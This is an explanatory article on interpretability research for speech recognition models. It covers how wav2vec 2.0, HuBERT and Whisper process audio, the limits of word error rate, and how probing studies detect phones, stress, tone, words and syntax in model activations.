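# What interpretability research asks of speech models beyond accuracy

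## What accuracy scores leave unanswered about speech models

A speech model is a neural network that turns recorded speech into a transcript, a label such as the language or the speaker's emotion, or a reply. The best-known task is transcription, called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Developers compare ASR models mainly by their word error rate, roughly the share of words that the model gets wrong. Interpretability research tries to establish what information a model extracts from the sound, which of that information affects the output, and whether people who rely on the output can use an explanation of it.

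### From a waveform to layers of numbers

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. Speech models commonly take 16,000 of them per second, so the word "fifteen", spoken in half a second, becomes 8,000 numbers. The network first shortens this list. In wav2vec 2.0, a model from Facebook AI, seven convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide along the signal) do this. The first shortens the list by a factor of 5 and the other six by a factor of 2 each, for a total factor of 320. A stretch of 320 measurements lasts 20 milliseconds and is called a frame. The network computes one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each frame. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, give the rate as 49 vectors a second. Each vector draws on 25 milliseconds of sound, so neighbouring frames overlap a little.

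The frame vectors then pass through a Transformer, a stack of layers in which every frame's vector takes in information from all the other frames. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 layers with 768 numbers per frame, and the larger has 24 layers with 1,024. These numbers are the model's activations, and one second of speech produces about 450,000 of them in the smaller version's Transformer layers (49 frames × 12 layers × 768 numbers). By the ninth layer, a frame's vector may carry information about the whole sentence, although it still corresponds to one 20-millisecond slice.

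Linguists instead divide speech into phones, which are single speech sounds as someone pronounced them. A phoneme is a category of phones that a language treats as the same sound. The *t* in "top" comes with a puff of air that the *t* in "stop" lacks, so they are two phones but one English phoneme. "Fifteen" has six phones, so in a half-second pronunciation they average about four frames each, but nothing in the architecture aligns the frames with the phones.

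### Self-supervised models, recognisers and speech LLMs

Wav2vec 2.0 belongs to the self-supervised family, whose members learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting parts of the signal that the training procedure has hidden. In this case the procedure replaces about 49% of the frames with a placeholder, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden frame the network has to pick out the true sound from 101 candidates, of which 100 come from other hidden frames in the same recording. Training minimises

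$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the Transformer's output at hidden frame $t$, $q_t$ is the true candidate, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The loss is small when the output points towards the true candidate and away from the others. No term in it refers to phones, words or grammar. (A second, smaller loss encourages the network to use its whole inventory of candidate sounds.)

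*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaces the multiple-choice task with label prediction. The researchers first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort frames into 100 groups by simple acoustic measurements, and trained the network to predict the group of each hidden frame. Then they clustered the activations at that network's sixth layer into 500 groups and trained again on the new labels. The groups only loosely match real speech sounds, but Hsu and colleagues argue that the network can learn from labels that are consistent even if they are not correct.

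To turn such a model into a speech recogniser, a developer adds an output layer and continues training on transcribed speech. With 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio and only ten minutes of transcribed recordings (48 clips), Baevski and colleagues reached word error rates of 4.8% on the easier test portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 8.2% on the harder one. They reasoned that a model that captures the structure of speech should need few labelled examples. That seems right, but the error rates don't show which structure the model has captured. They also depend on the separate language model that helps choose the transcript. Given the same ten minutes, the smaller speech model had an error rate of 9.1% on the easier portion with a simple model of four-word sequences, and 6.9% with a Transformer language model.

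Whisper, which OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), is an encoder-decoder recogniser. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into frame vectors. The decoder uses these vectors and the transcript so far to generate the next token (a word or piece of a word). Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it, some of which were wrong. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), an overview of the field, attributes Whisper's tolerance of noise and unfamiliar accents to the size and variety of this data. The decoder is the interesting part for interpretability because it is a kind of language model. After "the patient should take", some continuations are more likely than others regardless of the recording, so a word in the transcript may depend more on the preceding text than on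 the sound.

The newest family of speech models joins speech to a large language model (LLM). *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "pure" speech language models, which learn to continue sequences of sound units, from speech LLMs, which attach a speech encoder to a text language model. In a speech LLM, the encoder typically computes frame vectors, a connector converts them into the kind of vector the language model normally receives for written words, and the language model produces the answer. In the older alternative, a cascade, a recogniser writes a transcript that anyone can read, and a text-only language model answers from that transcript alone. A speech LLM has no transcript between the speech and the language model, so paralinguistic information, meaning what a voice conveys besides the words (emotion, emphasis, accent, age),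 could in principle reach the language model and change the answer.

Families of speech models overlap in practice. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers, with figures up to 27 March 2026. Six of the ten most accurate systems for short English recordings use an LLM as the decoder, and the best system with a self-supervised encoder ranks 53rd. Much interpretability work is about wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which are self-supervised, so its findings may not carry over to the most accurate recognisers.

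### What the word error rate counts

To compute the word error rate (WER), a program aligns the model's transcript with a correct one, finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, and divides:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "the patient should take fifteen milligrams at night" and a recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen". That is one substitution in eight words, so the word error rate (WER) is 12.5%. Dropping "the" instead would give the same WER, although the substitution more than triples the dose and the deletion doesn't change the meaning.

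Before counting errors, evaluators standardise the format of transcripts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, describes the usual steps in its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*: converting everything to lower case, expanding contractions, treating "twenty five" and "25" as equal, and deleting fillers such as "uh" and "um". This is sensible if the aim is a clean transcript, but it also means that a recogniser gets no credit for preserving hesitations, which a speech therapist might care about more than the words.

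Current systems are very good by this measure. In late November 2026, the lowest error rate on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 1.7%, for Alibaba Cloud's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview. ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 followed at 1.9%, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 scored 2.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 scored 2.3%. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 1.7% is two or three wrong words each minute.

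These figures come from a test on about eight hours of English, made up of requests like those people make to voice assistants, speeches in the European Parliament, and company earnings calls. Error rates differ on other recordings. Whisper Large v3 averages 7.44% on the short English recordings that Srivastav and colleagues used, 11.2% on English recordings longer than 30 seconds, and 4.81% across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The error rate can vary even for the same model on the same test set. Artificial Analysis measured Whisper Large v3 at 4.1% through one hosting company and 10.1% through another, presumably because the hosts prepare the audio or run the model differently.

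At error rates near 2%, mistakes in the transcripts used for scoring also start to matter. One parliamentary transcript that Artificial Analysis corrected had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a recogniser that got the word right would have been marked wrong.

An average WER also hides differences between speakers. If nine speakers in ten have a WER of 1% and the tenth has 11%, the average is 2%, assuming they all speak the same amount. Reporting results for each group of speakers can fix this, and scoring could also give a wrong drug dose more weight than a missing "the". Srivastav and colleagues note that earlier benchmarking efforts concluded that WER alone is not enough.

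Better scoring would still not explain why the recogniser wrote "fifty". Perhaps the activations for those frames failed to separate "-teen" from "-ty", because the room was noisy or the speaker swallowed the final *n*. Or perhaps they did separate the two, and the decoder wrote "fifty" because that dose was more common in its training text. Both faults produce the same transcript and WER but need different repairs. More training on noisy speech might help with the first and would probably do little for the second.

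### Why speech is harder to interpret than text

A text model receives its input already cut into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a researcher can replace the tokens for "fifteen" with those for "fifty" and compare what the model does. A recording is harder to edit this way. Hsu and colleagues explain that methods for text do not transfer directly to speech because speech is a continuous signal with many sounds in each utterance, no ready inventory of units, and no marked boundaries between them.

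Before studying how a model represents a word, researchers have to decide which frames belong to that word. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this with software that matches a known transcript to the recording and estimates the start and end of each phone and word. They then averaged the frame vectors within each phone or word. This is common practice, but *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found some frames within a word to be more informative than others, and averaging mixes the more informative frames with the rest.

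The other difficulty is that no two spoken versions of "fifteen" match, while the written word is always the same string. The speaker's voice, the neighbouring words, the microphone and the room all change the signal, and a single frame vector holds traces of all of them along with the content. A pattern in the activations that appears to separate "fifteen" from "fifty" might instead separate two speakers, if one of them said most of the fifteens.

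De Heer Kloots and colleagues guarded against this by analysing recordings of one man who had read many Dutch audiobooks. They also ran every measurement on a comparison model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds, because some apparent linguistic structure could just reflect the acoustics of the input. Because they used only one reader, their measurements cannot show whether the same patterns hold across voices.

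### The questions researchers ask instead

Much of the research examines which linguistic units and structures a model represents, such as phones, syllables, words, parts of speech, and the grammatical relations within a sentence. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), phonetic properties have received the most attention. Knowing how training changes a model's representations can also help a developer choose a model or decide how to adapt it.

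Accuracy scores also don't show how audio and text interact inside a speech LLM. The language model within it acquired most of its knowledge from text. A spoken question might activate the same internal mechanisms as its written version, or different ones that produce the same answer. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, published in May 2026, describes the extent of this sharing as unexplored. A related question is whether the model uses the voice at all, or only something equivalent to a transcript.

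The last question is which explanations help the people who depend on the output. A developer looking for a bug, a doctor checking a dictated note and a deaf person reading live captions make different decisions and have different amounts of time to make them, so an explanation that suits the developer could easily be useless to the other two.

Interspeech, the main annual conference on speech science and technology, took up these aims in *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, a three-hour tutorial held in Rotterdam on 17 August 2025. The tutorial started from the observation that speech research had lagged behind computer vision and text processing in explaining its models. It was meant to show how speech models "encode distinct features" and "utilize them in their inference". The first half taught ways of examining representations, including probing, which trains a simple predictor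 to read a property such as phone identity from the activations. The second half covered ways of scoring how much each frame or part of the input contributes. The programme had no slot on testing explanations with users.

The next day's special session had a similar motivation. Interspeech's call for papers said that researchers lacked a deep understanding of what information speech representations encode and what abstractions models learn in training, and it encouraged work with "actionable insights" for robustness, safety and the reduction of bias. The keynote speaker, Karen Livescu of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, was more cautious. In her abstract in the *Keynote Speaker Announcement* (2025), she lists what interpretability could do in principle, from choosing the best model for a task to comparing machine and human speech perception, but concedes that "it can be hard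 to tell" whether the methods achieve any of these goals.

A year later, the emphasis had moved to explanation as a basis for compliance and trust in deployed systems. *ECT-SpeechAI*, a special session at Interspeech 2026 in Sydney, was about this subject and included evaluation with users and other stakeholders among its topics.

### Present, used and helpful

Explanations of a speech model often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that information is present in the activations, that the model uses it to produce its output, and that knowing about it helps a person. The misheard dose shows how some of these can be true without the others.

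If a probe can tell from a recogniser's activations whether the speaker in a new recording said "fifteen" or "fifty", the activations contain that distinction. The recogniser may still write the wrong word, because the probe is a separate predictor and the decoder may not use the information the probe extracts. To show that the recogniser uses the distinction, a researcher has to alter the part of the activations that carries it, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and see whether the written word changes.

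*Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody, the melody, rhythm and stress of speech, in language models that accept audio. The models represent prosody internally but make too little use of it in their answers. The paper therefore tests whether changing the internal signal changes the output, and whether the neglected information can be recovered. It describes this failure as having no counterpart in text-only models, because the researcher has to follow the audio pathway, the language model and the final decision together.

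Neither kind of evidence shows whether an explanation helps anyone. A researcher might trace "fifty" to the exact frames responsible and give the doctor a coloured spectrogram that the doctor cannot read. A plain warning that the dose is uncertain might prompt the doctor to replay the recording, although it reveals nothing about how the model works. Researchers can test explanations by giving them to the people they are meant for and observing whether those people catch more errors or make better decisions. Such testing has hardly begun in clinical speech analysis. Ebraheem and colleagues (2026) reviewed explanation methods for medical uses of voice and speech in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They found that most studies relied on the researchers' own qualitative reading of the explanations, and that none explicitly reported an evaluation involving the relevant stakeholders.

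## Reading linguistic units from a model's internal activity

Most interpretability research on speech models tries to find out what information the activations contain. Researchers run recordings through a model, save the activations at every layer, and test whether they correspond to phones, syllables, words, stress, tone, grammar or meaning. They use several kinds of test, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

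### Decoding probes

A decoding probe takes activations as input and predicts a label. De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, used one to identify Dutch phones. They averaged the frame vectors within each phone and trained a logistic regression for each layer on audiobook recordings of eight speakers. The regression scores each of 37 possible phones with its own weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers, then picks the phone with the highest score. They measured its accuracy on three other speakers. Random guessing would be correct 2.7% of the time.

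A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to tell phones apart, but that information may not come from training. Phones differ in sound, and even a network with random weights preserves some of that difference. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed copies of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT saved throughout training. After 100 training steps, a probe located the boundaries between phones with an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) After 650,000 steps, the score was 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. The score for phoneme identity rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Training therefore accounts for most of the success at identifying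 phonemes but little of the success at finding boundaries.

Another worry is that the probe, rather than the model, identifies the phonemes. A powerful enough probe could learn to recognise phonemes from almost any faithful record of the sound. The probe in this experiment had a hidden layer of 256 units, which lets it combine activations in complicated ways, so Tanibata and colleagues repeated the phoneme test with a linear probe. The same layers performed best.

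A phone probe also doesn't show whether a model groups the different *t* sounds in "top" and "stop" together, as English does. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) criticises earlier work for neglecting this distinction between phones and phonemes.

### Clusters, similarities and triplets

Other tests measure distances between activation vectors. The silhouette score shows how well samples of the same category cluster together. For one sample, say a vector for the vowel in "cat", let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance to other samples of that vowel and $d_{\text{other}}$ the average distance to samples of the nearest other phone. Then

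$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{\max(d_{\text{other}},\, d_{\text{same}})}$$

If the distances are 2 and 5, the score is (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. A score near 0 means that the categories overlap. Because activations mix many properties, researchers often apply linear discriminant analysis (LDA) first. LDA uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the categories (36 directions for 37 phones) and discards the rest. LDA can find some separation by chance, so the score has to be computed on samples not used to choose the directions.

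Representational similarity analysis (RSA) suits properties without fixed categories, such as meaning. For the spoken words "doctor", "nurse" and "window", a researcher calculates the distance between each pair in the speech model's activations, does the same with a text model's word embeddings (vectors that place words used in similar contexts close together), and correlates the two lists. The correlation is high if "doctor" and "nurse" are closer to each other than to "window" in both. A high correlation may not show that the speech model represents meaning, however, because words with the same ending, for example, may be close together in both sound and meaning.

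The ABX test uses triplets in which A and X belong to the same category and B belongs to a different one. The model scores a point if X is closer to A than to B, so guessing gives 50%. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to stress and pitch. In one triplet, A is a speaker saying the noun "subject", B is the same speaker saying the verb "subject", and X is a different speaker saying the noun. Because A and B have the same speaker and the same phonemes, neither feature can help the model tell which one is closer to X. Since the recordings differ in length, a program stretches and compresses them in time to find the best match between their frames, then averages the distances along that match.

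ABX needs no training, but it measures something narrower than a probe does. Sun and colleagues distinguish information that exists in the activations from information that is prominent in them. A probe can give zero weight to every number unrelated to stress, whereas the distance used in ABX includes them all.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2025) compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch, on English, on parliamentary speeches in 23 languages, and on non-speech sound. The Dutch-trained model represented Dutch phones clearly better than the others when measured with trained probes and LDA, but its advantage was much less clear with ABX. They suggest that the information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the activation space. If so, a poor ABX score is weak evidence that a model lacks a distinction.

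### A probe for sentence structure

Grammar is about relations between words, so one label per word can't capture it. In a dependency parse, every word except one links to the word it depends on. In "the doctor checked the dose", both "doctor" and "dose" link to "checked", and each "the" links to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "doctor" is one link from "checked" and two from "dose".

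The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised for text models in 2019, looks for a linear transformation $B$ that makes distances between activations match these counts:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors for two words and $d(w_i, w_j)$ is the number of links between them. After fitting $B$ on parsed sentences, the researcher applies it to new ones, joins the words of each sentence with the shortest possible set of links, and counts how many of these links appear in the true parse.

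Neighbouring words often depend on each other, which makes the score easy to misread. A chain that joins every word to the next gets three of the four links right in "the doctor checked the dose". In their 2026 study of Dutch, de Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore compared the reconstructed links with both these chains and the true parses. The links from the fully trained speech models matched the true parses better than the chains, while those from a model trained on non-speech sound matched the chains better.

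### Nine levels of structure in models trained on Dutch

This 2026 study applied all these kinds of test except the plain decoding probe to one set of models. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six of the models on 831 hours of Dutch: 537 hours from the Spoken Dutch Corpus (which includes conversations and interviews), 211 hours of audiobooks, and 83 hours of short sentences read aloud. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models, two were first-iteration HuBERT models (trained on the acoustic clusters), and two were second-iteration HuBERT models (trained on the clusters of layer-6 activations). The models in each pair started from different random weights, and all six had 12 Transformer layers.

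The researchers tested nine levels of structure:

| Level | Test | Highest score in wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | RSA with standard measurements of the sound spectrum | Early layers, before phones |
| Phones | Clustering of 37 phones | Early layers, after acoustics |
| Syllable type | Clustering of 20 consonant-vowel patterns | Early layers, after phones |
| Syllable form | Clustering of 100 syllables | Early layers, after phones |
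| Word form | Clustering of 250 words | Layer 7 |
| Homophones | ABX on words that sound alike but differ in meaning | Layer 7 |
| Word meaning | RSA with embeddings from a text model | Layer 7 |
| Part of speech | Clustering of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Layer 7 |
| Syntax | Structural probe | Layer 7 |

Some of these tests include safeguards against correlated features. A word's identity usually reveals its part of speech, so a part-of-speech test could produce a positive result from word identity alone. The researchers prevented this by using different words for fitting and scoring. They also measured similarity in meaning separately within each part of speech. The homophone test is harder to protect because many Dutch homophones are forms of the same word, such as the present and past tense of a verb, and speakers may pronounce them slightly differently even though dictionaries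 list the same sounds.

The early layers follow the standard linguistic order, from acoustics to phones to syllables. Above the syllable, however, word form, meaning and grammar all peak in the same layers. De Heer Kloots and colleagues conclude that layers are organised more by timescale than by abstraction, since a word's form and its meaning belong to the same stretch of speech.

The pattern across checkpoints is similar. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT, the acoustic score rose steeply in the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. Around the same point, most other scores in wav2vec 2.0 overtook those of the model trained on non-speech sound. Part of speech took until about step 25,000 and syntax until about step 50,000. Scores for meaning and homophones sometimes levelled off before the score for word form, so models don't always learn abstract properties later.

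Syntax may come last because a model has to tell words apart before it can represent relations between them. Or the model may only begin to combine information from beyond a single word, syntactic or not, late in training. The order of learning fits both explanations. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate them by suppressing word forms during training and testing whether syntax still emerges.

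The baseline may explain some of the delay, because word order alone is enough for a fair score on the structural probe, and a speech model has to beat that score. But the baseline can't explain all of the delay, because when the researchers doubled the training to 200,000 steps, syntax was the only level that kept improving in every model they tested.

The test recordings were all audiobooks, so the layer-by-layer results may well differ for dialogue. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to transcribe Dutch audiobooks. After 100,000 steps of pretraining, second-iteration HuBERT had a word error rate of 8% on held-out audiobooks and 65% to 67% on face-to-face conversations. The audiobook results may reveal little about how these models represent conversational speech, which they mostly fail to transcribe.

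### Why second-iteration HuBERT is different

In second-iteration HuBERT, scores for phones, syllables and word forms stay high through the last layer, while scores for meaning and syntax peak earlier and then decline. These levels also develop more in parallel during training than in the first iteration. Both iterations learn by predicting cluster labels, so the difference must come from the labels.

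Huo and Dunbar (2025) tested this directly in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They built a version of HuBERT that uses wav2vec 2.0's multiple-choice loss, and trained both it and the original HuBERT for two iterations. They measured the results with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of activations that correlate best with a set of labels. After one iteration, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7. After two, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less towards the final layers. Changing the loss had no comparable effect. Longer training didn't explain the difference either, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both iterations combined still resembled the first-iteration models.

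A likely explanation is that the last layers have to produce the training targets. When the targets are clusters of acoustic measurements, these layers shift back towards representing acoustics. Clusters of layer-6 activations already leave out some acoustic detail, so the last layers can keep representing phones and words. The drawback is that the final layers hold less information about the speaker with each iteration, as Huo and Dunbar found.

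Tanibata and colleagues saw the same shift in English. After 250,000 updates, phoneme identity was easiest to decode at layer 5 in first-iteration HuBERT and at layer 9 in the second. The exact layers are weak evidence, because the margin at layer 5 was under 0.002 and each model was trained only once. Averages over groups of layers are more convincing. The average F1 score for layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 at the end of the first iteration to 0.74 at the end of the second, while the average for layers 1 to 3 hardly changed.

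It is less obvious why the second iteration also improves scores for grammar. The new labels came from layer 6 of the first-iteration Dutch models, where scores for part of speech and syntax were no better than the non-speech model's. Yet the second-iteration models scored higher on both than the first-iteration models did at any layer. Apparently, a model can learn some grammar by training on labels that contain little detectable grammar.

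### Stress, tone and the language of the training data

Speech also conveys information through pitch, length and loudness. Tanibata and colleagues could read absolute pitch, the simplest case, best from layer 1 at every checkpoint. The middle layers best showed whether a pitch was high or low for that speaker, although the differences between layers were small. These layers seem to lose some information about absolute pitch but represent pitch in a form that is comparable across voices.

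In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) found that word stress was easiest to detect from a fairly late layer of a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 128 languages. They averaged the frames of each vowel in two-syllable words and trained classifiers to tell stressed from unstressed syllables in Dutch, English, German, Polish and Hungarian. Of the four Transformer layers they tested (5, 11, 17 and 23), layer 17 gave the most accurate classifiers in every language, and these were far more accurate than classifiers that used the vowel's duration, loudness or pitch. Classifiers trained on one language were less accurate on the others.

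The Polish and Hungarian results are hard to interpret. Two-syllable words in these languages almost always have stress on the first syllable, so Bentum and colleagues labelled every first syllable as stressed. As they acknowledge, a classifier could then get a perfect score by detecting where words begin, without any information about stress. The problem is smaller in Dutch, English and German, where 16% to 25% of the words had stress on the second syllable.

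Even carefully matched pairs can differ in more than the feature being tested. Sun and colleagues ran their prosodic ABX test on 17 models, using each model's best layer. Error rates for English stress were no higher than 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But the models did best on pairs such as the noun and verb "project", in which an unstressed vowel also becomes weaker, so vowel quality probably accounts for some of the success. Japanese pitch accent and Mandarin tone give clearer evidence because they depend more on pitch, and the best models had error rates of 19% and 5% on them, respectively.

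In a tone language such as Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern can determine which word it is, so *mā* means "mother" and *mǎ* means "horse". Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, probed models trained on Mandarin, Vietnamese, Cantonese, English and French. Some strings of phonemes occur more often with one tone than another, so a probe could predict the tone without using pitch. To prevent this, the researchers tested on strings absent from the probe's training data. For comparison, they also trained probes on pitch curves, on acoustic measurements, and on a text model's vectors for the same Mandarin characters. Every layer of every speech model did better than all three on Mandarin, including in the English and French models, though accuracy in those two dropped sharply in the final layers. *How Far Do SSL Speech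 Models Listen for Tone?* (2025) reports that middle-to-high layers are best for tone in four Southeast Asian languages.

Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, examined how much a speech model's training language affects how it represents phones and tones. They tested wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese on all four languages and Thai. Probes for phones and tones did best in the middle layers whatever the language. A match between training and test language helped from about layers 4 to 6 onwards, but usually not by much. The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, possibly in part because its model had 13,000 hours of training data, compared with about 1,000 for Mandarin.

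Gubian and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same speakers, which could have inflated the scores. They justify this with earlier evidence that new speakers make little difference. Their geometric analysis is also somewhat reassuring, because the directions that separate speakers were nearly at right angles to those that separate phones, and removing the speaker directions preserved most of the variation between phones.

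The Dutch comparison of 2025 shows a larger effect of the training language once the models have to transcribe. De Heer Kloots and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same 78 hours of read Dutch and measured word error rates:

| Pretraining data | Read speech | Face-to-face dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 831 hours | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| 23 languages, 100,000 hours | 12.7% | 78.8% |
| English, 960 hours | 21.5% | 84.4% |
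| Non-speech sound, 600 hours | 43.5% | 94.9% |

The multilingual model did worse than the Dutch model, even though its training data included 4,500 hours of Dutch, over five times as much as the Dutch model had. But the multilingual recordings were all from the European Parliament, and only the Dutch model's data included conversations, so the type of speech, rather than the number of languages, could explain much of the gap in dialogue. Internal measurements also differed more between models on dialogue than on audiobooks. Studies that use only read speech might therefore underestimate how much the training data matters.

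### Words as sounds and words as meanings

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound similar, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "puppy". At every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and two related models, the similar-sounding pairs had more similar activations than the synonyms. The synonyms' activations were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs.

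In the same study, Choi and colleagues cast doubt on a popular test of whether speech models understand commands, such as turning on the lights in the bathroom. The models classified the commands with over 99% accuracy, but a decision tree that received only the count of each word in a command scored 100%, so a model can do well on the test without representing what the commands mean.

Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, object to the way the 2024 study measured similarity. Choi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which covers all dimensions at once, so a small set of dimensions could represent meaning accurately and hardly affect the result. This is the same weakness that makes ABX less sensitive than a probe. Huo and Dunbar instead asked whether a linear probe could identify words after they had removed the sounds. For each phoneme, they estimated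 the average activation vector and subtracted it from every frame with that phoneme. In HuBERT's layer 9, this cut the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%. (Always guessing the most common phoneme would give about 12%.)

The word probe had to choose among more than 8,000 words from a single frame. Before the subtraction, its accuracy was over 90% in the best layers of both HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and removing phonemes changed the overall pattern little. Removing sequences of three phonemes lowered accuracy more, but the best layers still did clearly better than the 50% accuracy of guessing the most common word for each sequence. The frames in the middle of a word therefore carry information about the whole word, not just the nearby sounds.

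A model could identify a word without representing its meaning, and Huo and Dunbar don't claim otherwise. It could combine sounds over a long stretch and still have no information about what "dog" and "puppy" have in common. The Dutch study is better evidence for meaning because it found some similarity to text embeddings beyond part of speech, but those embeddings also reflect parts of words, such as endings. The 2024 conclusion still holds as a description of distances between activations. How much meaning a probe could extract remains an open question, since the 2024 study didn't measure it.

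### How much each property contributes

A decoding probe can't show which of two properties a model represents more strongly. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wav2vec 2.0. At the best layer for each task, a probe identified the speaker of a single frame with 94.5% accuracy and its phone with 70.3% (both averaged so that every speaker or phone counts equally). These scores don't establish that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, and a probe needs only a small, consistent difference to tell two speakers apart.

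Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. It predicts the activations from known properties of the speech:

1. Choose random frames from recordings. The researchers used about 230,000 frames from LibriSpeech audiobooks.
2. Describe each frame with sets of features: acoustic measurements, the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, syntax, and vocabulary (a text embedding of the current word).
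3. Fit a linear regression that reconstructs the frame's activations from all the features, and measure its error on frames held out for testing.
4. Remove one set of features, fit the regression again, and see how much the error grows.

The measure of error is unexplained variance (UV):

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the activations around their average, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error that remains after the reconstruction.

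Suppose the total variation at some layer is 1,000. The regression with all features leaves an error of 600, so UV is 0.60. Removing the phone features raises the error to 720 and UV to 0.72. Removing the speaker's identity instead raises them to 630 and 0.63. Phones contribute 0.12 and the speaker 0.03, even if a decoding probe identifies speakers more accurately than phones. These figures measure only what a set adds to all the others. If phones and acoustic measurements can explain the same variation, removing either one alone does not raise UV, because the other still explains it.

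Shen and colleagues found that phones and acoustics each contributed more than speaker identity in wav2vec 2.0, both before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. The number of features probably doesn't explain this result. A larger set can explain more by size alone, but the speaker set had roughly 250 features, one per speaker, while the phone set had only a few dozen. A more serious concern is that a speaker label is the same for every frame, so in a linear regression it can only shift all of a speaker's activations by a fixed amount. If a voice affects vowels and consonants differently, the label can't capture that, and the method would underestimate the speaker's contribution.

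The encoding probe also provides evidence on whether syntax scores merely reflect vocabulary. The two are correlated, since text embeddings of single words alone predicted part of speech correctly 63% of the time. But removing the syntax features increased unexplained variance even when the vocabulary features remained, though by less than removing vocabulary did. Shen and colleagues conclude that the activations contain syntactic information that vocabulary can't account for.

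The ranking of vocabulary and syntax is not very informative, because vocabulary had 100 features and syntax had far fewer. When the researchers compressed vocabulary to 25 features, it kept only about 57% of its contribution. The separate contribution of syntax is more credible, but the syntax features included a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, so some of the effect may come from these rather than from grammar.

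### Decodable information that a system may not use

The two kinds of probe can give very different results, as they did for a version of wav2vec 2.0 that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the phone features barely changed UV, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly everything unexplained. A decoding probe could still identify phones there better than chance, so a little phone information remained in layers that now served a different task. Neither successful decoding nor a high contribution proves that the model uses the information, because both methods only observe the activations.

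Information can also be lost when one model's activations are passed to another. Many systems that generate speech or combine it with text first sort the activations into a few hundred clusters, then replace each frame's activations with the centre of the nearest cluster. Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, probed HuBERT-type models before and after this step, using only vowels. For Mandarin, the F1 score for tone fell from 0.94 to 0.70 with 500 clusters, while the score for phones stayed at 0.99. For Yorùbá, a tone language of West Africa, the score for tone fell from 0.92 to 0.77 and the score for phones only from 0.97 to 0.95.

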